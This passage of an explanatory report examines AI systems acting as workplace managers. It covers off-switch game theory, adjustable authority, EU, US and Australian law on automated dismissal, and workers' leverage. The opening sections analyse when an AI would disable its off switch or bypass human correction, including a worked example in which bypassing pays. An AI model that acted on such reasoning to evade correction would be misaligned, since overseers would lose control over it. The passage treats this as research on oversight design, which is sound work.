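If the action is good with some other probability p, of at least one half, the AI does better by deferring only while the person's error rate ε is below 1 − p, the chance that the AI would be wrong if it simply acted. An AI that is 95% sure has a reason to defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Progress that makes AI managers more useful could therefore also weaken their reason to accept correction.

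In the paper, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. By its formula, a person who errs 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 45% of the time when the stakes are 1. But real people can be careless about serious matters too.

However, a careless reviewer does not always give the AI a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the reviewer allows every good action and stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. Deferring is then worth about 2.5, still slightly more than acting at once. The AI leaves the switch alone, but most bad actions go ahead, so an AI that never resists its overseers may still be one they rarely stop.

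The result needs strong assumptions:

- The AI's only aim is to benefit the person. An AI that valued the action at +10 whatever the person wanted would gain nothing by waiting and would lose whenever the person said no.
- The AI is uncertain, and its probabilities are accurate. If it is certain that the action is good, even a perfect person adds nothing, and any risk of human error favours acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that an AI facing a fallible person keeps the switch only if it is uncertain.
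- Asking is free. If waiting for an answer cost 4 in the example, the AI would gain nothing by asking even a perfect person.
- The game is played once, and the person's choice is the AI's only source of information about what the person wants. Otherwise, the AI might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.
- The person knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

Designers cannot solve the problem just by making an AI less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially if it has many options.

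The assumption about shared knowledge is the hardest to satisfy with an AI manager, because the AI may have read every message and timesheet. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system the computer has. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

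| Computer's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks but cannot tell the person which code it has, the person's best policy is to allow the code on a new system and refuse it on an old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. Although the AI shares the person's goal and the person is perfectly rational, both do better when the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch.

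If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average payoff would be 2. Full information would therefore remove the conflict, but partial information may not. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the AI deferred less when the person was better informed or when the two could exchange limited messages. So a one-page summary from an AI manager may not make a board's veto safer.

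### Fixed limits and earned authority

A fixed limit is easy to understand and audit, but it applies equally to an AI with a long good record and one installed yesterday. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an AI's ability to do a task does not justify giving it authority over that task, and that its authority should widen or narrow as the evidence changes.

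*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) tests this idea in simulated financial markets. Each investment decision blends an AI's recommendation with that of an established process. The AI's weight rises when the evidence for it improves and falls when the risks grow, regardless of how confident the AI says it is. The table gives average annual growth over 500 simulations for each kind of AI.

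| Kind of AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Blend with adjustable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjustable authority avoided most of the damage from a poor AI but captured only a third of the available gain from a perfect AI. When the AI failed partway through, the portfolio's worst fall averaged 12.5%, compared with 35% for the AI alone.

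Dixon also compares six rules for setting the AI's weight. The adjustable rule ranks first overall and a fixed weight ranks last, but half of the ranking comes from a score that the adjustable rule was designed to maximise. On investment returns relative to risk, the adjustable rule only ties for first with a much simpler rule based on the AI's stated confidence, while the fixed weight is still last. The simulations therefore support adjusting an AI's authority more clearly than they support Dixon's method of adjusting it.

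A good record can also be misleading. An AI with a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each decision has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 decisions without one. People can also come to trust an AI with a large contract because of its record on small orders, though the contract may require different abilities. If the record consists of approvals by people who barely read the proposals, the AI gains authority because its reviewers are careless.

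Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, combines both approaches. An agent can gain or lose authority under a fixed ceiling, but no evidence that it produces can raise the ceiling. A shop might let its AI spend $200 at a time at first and up to $2,000 after a good year, while anything above $5,000 always needs the owner. Zhang proves that the agent cannot exceed the ceiling however much it changes, provided that:

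- every action passes through the control software,
- the software correctly identifies what each action would do,
- agents can pass on only part of their own authority, and
- nothing interferes with the monitor.

Zhang's title points to another problem, that agents learn new skills and change their methods after people have authorised them. An owner who replaces the underlying model should reconsider any authority granted on the old model's record, even if the AI keeps its name.

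Narrowing an AI's authority is also harder in practice than widening it. A firm that gives its AI control of scheduling may lay off its human schedulers. If the AI later performs worse, the firm has nobody to hand the work back to.

### Whoever configures the AI

Somebody has to write the AI's goal, set its permissions and decide which records it relies on. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents move power within an organisation to whoever controls these settings. An agent without ambitions would be "a perfect instrument" for the person who configured it, whereas human subordinates have ambitions of their own and may resist an order.

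Suppose an AI manager proposes a formal warning when a worker is late three times in a month, and an engineer lowers the threshold to two. If 50 of the firm's 1,000 workers were late exactly twice that month, the AI proposes 50 more warnings. A supervisor may confirm that each worker was late twice and approve the warnings without ever learning that the rule has changed. The engineer has no formal authority over any worker but has affected more of them than the supervisor probably will in a month.

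Shariff's argument assumes that the agent follows its settings, which developers cannot guarantee. If the agent does not follow them, the person who configures it has less control than Shariff suggests, but the board does not have more control as a result.

Some of this power lies outside the firm, with the company that develops the model. That company shapes how the model behaves, including how strictly it manages workers, before any customer configures it.

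Shariff recommends that a board risk committee, internal auditors or an outside firm, rather than the technology department that runs the agent, check who sets its objective, permissions and records. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. A board could start by requiring a second person to approve any change to the agent's settings, and by recording each change in a log the agent cannot edit. The second person would have to understand the settings, and in a small firm the only people who do may work for the supplier.

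## What the law reserves for a human decision

A firm that reserves dismissals for people can drop that rule when reviews become expensive, but for some decisions and some workers, the law requires a person to decide. Suppose the warehouse worker who got a warning because of a broken clock-in terminal gets two more warnings, and the AI manager recommends dismissal. A supervisor opens the recommendation, reads a three-line summary and clicks "approve" ten seconds later. The warehouse is in the Netherlands, where European Union law applies and judges have ruled on similar cases.

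### Did software decide alone?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A dismissal qualifies because it ends a contract, but there is dispute over what counts as "solely" automated.

The article has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer relying on the contract or on consent must still let the worker bring in a human, give their side and contest the outcome. Neither exception fits a dismissal well. Employees can rarely refuse consent freely, and it is hard to argue that a contract requires automated dismissal when firms have long dismissed people without it.

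The article doesn't stop software from scoring workers or recommending that a firm dismiss them. If the supervisor's click counts as a human decision, the ban no longer applies, and neither does the right to human intervention that comes with its exceptions. A supervisor who adds almost nothing could therefore leave the worker with less protection than if the software had decided alone.

In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, Europe's data protection authorities require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind judges, so the courts had to settle how much human involvement is enough.

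### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain the bank's decision. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if people do not invoke it.

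This reasoning could help the warehouse worker, especially if an outside supplier runs the AI manager. If a recommendation to dismiss nearly always leads to dismissal, the worker can argue that the recommendation was the decision. But the judges set no figure for "strongly", and a high approval rate may mean only that the recommendations were good. SCHUFA also involved two separate organisations, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when one firm both runs the software and employs the supervisor.

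The worker can also ask how the system reached its result. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

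### More than a symbolic act

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on lawsuits by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and examined what the human reviewers had done. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed those drivers' cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal judges expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed, but the company had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. Nor had anyone discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. The judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. In the Ola case, they ordered Ola to explain its use of automated profiles, including a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

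A Dutch court applying this test to the warehouse would ask whether the supervisor could see the terminal's fault log, whether she spoke to the worker, and what she could do if she disagreed. The employer would struggle to defend a ten-second review. The employer would also have to produce the evidence, which matters because the worker cannot see the supervisor's screen.

Regulators have so far had an easier case to make. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original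 complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not need to decide how much intervention would have been enough.

Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Human review of those cases would probably have taken little work, since at two hours per driver, one person could have finished all 126 in a little over six weeks.

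### An attempt to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a simplification of digital law. Under its draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer could then have argued that automated dismissals were necessary even if its supervisors could have decided them. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

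National governments resisted the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the governments' first compromise text left it out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but the reform also needs the European Parliament's agreement. Britain has already relaxed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention.

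### Stronger rights for platform workers

A stricter law, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, could apply if the worker delivered parcels through an app instead of packing them in a warehouse. The directive covers companies that organise work through digital platforms and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management apply to self-employed workers as well as employees.

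Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, "or any other decision of equivalent detriment". The last phrase makes the rule harder to evade. A platform that withheld orders from a courier until the courier quit could have difficulty arguing that no human needed to make that decision.

The courier also gets rights after the decision under Article 11:

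- The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect.
- It must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons.
- If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, precisely and with adequate grounds.
- If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, where this is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

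The directive protects the reviewers too. Platforms must employ enough of them and give them the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. This makes it safer for them to reject a recommendation, but it helps less against indirect pressure, such as a target of 40 cases in a morning.

At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

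### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive in place, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

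The remaining parts may take a while. The main provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for one.

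Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company if their country has not transposed it into national law. A courier in Bratislava can therefore rely on the new rights, while one in Berlin has to fall back on the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. The Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay, which puts pressure on them but does not restore any worker's account. It fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistle-blowers late (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

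### The AI Act and the ordinary workplace

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems used to manage warehouse workers. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers.

Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before starting to use the system.

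Neither article reserves the dismissal itself for a human. An employer could comply with both by having trained staff oversee an AI that makes the decisions, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act doesn't protect overseers from dismissal.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems that were already on the market until their design changes significantly.

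The European Parliament wants to extend something like the platform rules to every workplace. In December 2025 it asked the Commission to propose a directive under which only humans could make decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes to pay. Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, and its request does not bind employers. That same month, the Commission opened consultations with employers and unions on a planned Quality Jobs Act, which included algorithmic management as a topic.

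### The United States

Most American workers have no general protection against a poorly reasoned dismissal, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Private employers can usually dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

California came close to changing this for automated decisions in 2025, when its legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7). The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review the software's output alongside other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. The bill's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced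 a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, must tell people beforehand, explain the outcome on request, and let people opt out. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

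The Californian rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The warehouse supervisor would probably fail the second requirement. Andon Labs' staff would probably have met all three when they reviewed the dismissal at Andon Market, since they supplied information that the AI had overlooked.

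Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers, including in discipline and dismissal decisions, and has required them to disclose its use. Employers may still let software dismiss someone, as long as they give notice and the effect is not discriminatory.

### Australia's tribunal

Australia relies more on review after the decision. Since February 2025, platform workers who have worked regularly for at least six months have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. The commission can order the platform to reactivate the account and restore lost pay. An accompanying code covers warnings, reasons and access to a human representative.

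This approach depends less on whether the original decision is classed as human or automated. A platform gains little by adding a token reviewer, because the tribunal examines whether the deactivation was fair. But the approach helps only workers who apply, and they normally have just 21 days to do so.

| Rule | Would it cover the warehouse worker? | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
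| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if software in effect decided alone | No solely automated decision with serious effects, with exceptions | May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | No, only people working through platforms | A human decides on suspension, termination and equivalent measures | December 2026, where transposed |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Competent overseers who can override the system | December 2027 |
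| California privacy rules | In California, if the business is large enough | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | January 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | In Illinois | Notice, and no discriminatory effect | January 2026 |
| Australian deactivation rules | No, only platform workers | A tribunal can reverse an unfair deactivation | February 2025 |

### Who answers for a wrong dismissal

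A dismissed worker's claim is against the employer, because an AI manager is not a legal person and cannot be sued. The employer is responsible for the dismissal whether a human manager or a program made the decision. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo in 2020 because its software had reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike.

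Suppliers may share the responsibility. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a company that produces a decisive score can itself count as making the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of screening software that many employers use. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the company had discriminated. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a worker who lost only wages.

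Inside the firm, blame may fall on somebody else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, who had misjudged the state of the reactor. But a light in the control room had misled them about a valve that had stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

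The warehouse supervisor is in a similar position. She saw "three late arrivals" without the fault log, and had dozens of other cases waiting. If a court finds the dismissal unlawful, the employer pays, but it can then discipline her for approving it. A law that requires a human decision ensures that there is someone who can be disciplined in this way. The Platform Work Directive's safeguards would do more for a reviewer who was punished for overriding the software than for one who approved too quickly because she had no time to do otherwise.

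### Does a human requirement make matters worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Green argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect, since they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and can add their own. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed systems. An official who would never let software alone decide who goes to prison may accept the software if a judge has the final say, even if the judge rarely changes the result. The policies also shift responsibility from the people who chose the system to those who operate it.

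Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first argument. For example, the testers let through most of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted. But that evidence comes mostly from people who handle many cases quickly. A firm with 1,000 workers might dismiss 50 in a year. If a reviewer spent four hours on each case, including a conversation with the worker, the reviews would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. It is therefore much more realistic to require a human decision for every dismissal than for every shift or rating.

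Defenders of oversight also accept part of the criticism. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. They recommend explicit duties, training, enough time and several layers of checking. They also treat oversight as one part of managing risk, since it cannot deal with every danger.

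The Amsterdam rulings are another reply to Green's objection. The drivers could win because Article 22 of data protection law already required human involvement, so judges could examine whether the human involvement in Uber's reviews was real. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that a person's mere presence can satisfy, and weaker against the Platform Work Directive or the Californian definition.

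Even those two rules set conditions for the review without measuring its results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Employers could measure this by planting errors for reviewers to catch, but none of these rules explicitly requires such a test. Requiring one would bring the law closer to Green's proposal and keep the human decision.

### Do people use these rights, and do they help?

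The Uber case shows that legal rights are valuable but can work slowly. It began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations, so later drivers may have benefited even if the appeal succeeds. The fine doesn't compensate any drivers, but Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

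Even workers who win in court may not get the information they are owed. After the 2023 appeal ruling, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because the company had not given two drivers the required information about the automated decisions against them.

There is some evidence that reviewing a case again changes the outcome. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the survey is representative, about 15 in every 100 workers had lost access to work over accusations of which they were later cleared. But the figures are self-reported, and they do not show how many others were wrongly deactivated and never cleared, or whether a human decision at the start would have prevented the mistakes.

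Employers can also avoid such rules by deciding that the rules do not apply to them. New York City requires a bias audit for software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the rest may have broken the law, while others may not have used such software or may have decided that their managers kept enough discretion for the law not to apply. Outsiders cannot tell which, because each employer makes that judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

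## Whether being needed as workers gives people power

A law that reserves decisions for people lasts only as long as governments are willing to keep and enforce it. Workers have an older source of influence, labour leverage, which comes from their ability to stop doing work that others depend on. An AI manager cannot stock a shelf or climb a ladder, so the people who do these things might be able to restrain it even without formal authority over it.

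### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without them. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the institutions' dependence on people may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

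Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and consumers have money to spend mainly because employers need their work and pay wages for it. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need made states more responsive. Rulers had a reason to build schools if they wanted a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army.

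If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and rely on automated surveillance and weapons. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring voters. This could happen without any AI seeking power, as long as each firm and ministry kept choosing whatever worked better or cost less.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources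 Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may therefore help rulers avoid democracy more than it helps them dismantle it. But every petrostate has still needed soldiers and officials, so the comparison only covers what happens when rulers stop depending on their citizens for taxes.

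*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well institutions serve people now. History supports a related objection, that an institution can need people without serving them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people and made labour scarce. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of Eastern Europe landlords eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. Scarcity helped workers who could leave for a better offer, and it gave landlords elsewhere a reason to stop people from leaving.

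### When the work stays and the decisions go

Kulveit and colleagues mainly consider a future in which AI replaces both human labour and human judgement. They give less attention to a period in which AI makes the decisions and people still carry them out, as at Andon Market. During such a period, institutions would still depend on people, but mostly for physical work.

Using judgement at work gives people influence without open disobedience. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials interpret laws as they apply them, and that soldiers and police can question orders. A benefits official, for example, can accept a form that arrives a day late. If an AI checks the dates and the official only delivers the refusal letter, the official loses that influence. The official can still decline to deliver the letter, but this is open disobedience, and the AI can ask someone else.

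Both kinds of cooperation mattered in Germany in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Many senior officials refused to carry out his orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and a general strike shut down transport and utilities. Kapp gave up after four days. With an obedient AI running the ministries and the bank, he could have done without the officials. He would still have needed the railway and power workers, so the strike might have defeated him even without the officials' refusal.

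Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. One reason they give is that security forces are more likely to change sides when protesters are unarmed. The effect of such defections is hard to measure, since soldiers may also desert a government that is already losing. But if soldiers' refusal to fire does matter, replacing them with drones removes that obstacle for a government. Human soldiers directed by an AI would still pose part of it, because they could decline to fire, although the AI would immediately identify those who did.

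### Needed but easy to replace

In an ordinary workplace, refusing work gives workers power only if the employer needs the work and can't easily replace them, and if they can act together and go without pay for a while. When an AI is the employer, workers who want to influence what it does, as well as what it pays, also have to know what their work is for.

When an AI directs the work, an employer may need just as many people but find each of them easier to replace. Take a warehouse where a strike costs the firm $50,000 a day. If new staff need 30 days to learn the job, a strike could cost up to $1.5 million before replacements are ready. If an AI can guide newcomers through every step and make them useful in three days, the most the firm can lose is $150,000. It then has little reason to agree to demands that would cost more than that, so the workers have lost nine-tenths of their leverage.

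Even skilled workers can overestimate how hard they are to replace. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them. It kept much of the air traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike.

Knowledge that nobody has written down protects workers better. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears. The rest of humanity would still have the machines and the textbooks, but might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable. An AI that directs people through cameras and microphones would be well placed to collect it, so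 workers could lose their protection by doing their jobs.

### Acting together on a platform

Platform workers have often protested, even though they rarely share a workplace and an app can offer any job they refuse to someone else. *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (2022), by Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, counted 1,271 protests by ride-hailing, delivery and courier workers in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. Pay was the most common cause.

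Some drivers used the software's rules to their advantage. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together for a minute or two just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the price, and the drivers switched their apps back on. Conditions favored them. Passengers wanted to leave immediately, few other drivers were close enough to step in, and the drivers could talk to one another while they waited. They also understood how the app set the price, and they lost almost nothing by going offline for a minute.

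A refusal that depends on thousands of strangers is harder to sustain. Couriers for DoorDash set up a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged members to turn down any order that paid less than $7, hoping the app would respond by offering more. Every courier who accepted a lower-paying order weakened the plan. Other tactics help one worker at the expense of others. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that people had hung phones in trees outside a Whole Foods shop near Chicago, apparently because Amazon's software gave delivery jobs to drivers whose phones were closest.

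Deliveroo riders in London held a more conventional strike in August 2016, when the company tried out a rate of £3.75 per delivery instead of £7 an hour plus £1 per delivery. The company agreed not to force the new terms on them, although payment per delivery later became normal. The app had accidentally given riders a way to meet by directing them to wait for orders at central points, where many got to know one another. An AI manager that could read their messages and had an interest in preventing strikes could send them to wait in different streets.

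*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that platforms can reorganise work faster than workers can organise a response. Workers may also be less inclined to organise if they resent a pay cut less when it comes from an AI, as the Minecraft workers seemed to. But workers can use AI too, which should make it much cheaper for a union to pool drivers' records and work out how a platform divides fares, as researchers did for Uber.

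### Knowing what the work is for

People can strike for better pay without knowing what they are helping to make, but they have to know the purpose of their work to refuse it as harmful. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Intercept later reported that gig workers hired through another firm had labelled images for the same project without knowing who would use them, so they had no way of knowing there was anything to object to.

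An AI manager could divide many jobs so that one person delivers a crate, another connects a cable and a third reads a number from a dial, and each instruction sounds harmless. The AI might not be hiding anything, because narrow instructions may be the quickest way to direct untrained people. A firm or a regulator could require the AI to explain what each task contributes to. Workers would then need a way to check the explanation, such as talking to the people who do the steps before and after theirs.

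### Affording to refuse

How long people can hold out depends on their savings and on what other work they could get. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that tighter job markets "give workers options" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). People with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. If AI takes over office jobs and former office workers compete for physical ones, everyone in physical work has fewer options.

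A guaranteed income from the state would let people turn down bad jobs, which could strengthen workers while employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that once employers no longer need workers, the income would give the state leverage over people who have nothing else to live on.

### Physical work under AI direction

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a whole economy in which AI decides and people do the work. It considers what happens to physical production once AI can do people's cognitive work. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers at first, then robots, and perhaps eventually machines that build things atom by atom.

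While people still do the physical work, they might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and advise them in real time. It would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone involved. All this requires better AI but no new kind of robot, so it could spread quite quickly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three effects:

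| Effect | Gain in output | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Firms far above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People move into manual work when their cognitive work is no longer useful |

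The product is 12, rounded down to about 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that output could grow this much within a few years.

The estimate could easily be too high. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two effects may count part of the gain twice. The best firms also tend to have better equipment, which an AI cannot supply by giving advice. With the lowest figures for workers and firms, and nobody switching from office work, output would rise only about 2.6 times. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain how large these gains are.

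They don't claim that this would be good for workers, and they note that people might lose some of their freedom. Pay for physical work could rise, although this is less clear if many more people are looking for such work. Wages could also become more equal, because people who all follow an AI's instructions are easier to substitute for one another. So the economy could depend more on human physical work than it does today, even though each worker would be easier to replace.

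This arrangement ends because there is a limit to how productive people can be. Once AI has brought workers close to that limit, firms that want more output have a strong reason to build robots. People keep the tasks they are relatively best at until robots can do everything better. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plentiful AI labour and current physical technology, robots that build more robots could double their number in about a year.

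### How long the work stays necessary

Binder reaches a similar growth rate from different data. Using official figures on what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Growth would take several years to reach that rate, because today's economy has few of the machines needed to build robots. During that time, factories might well employ more people than before.

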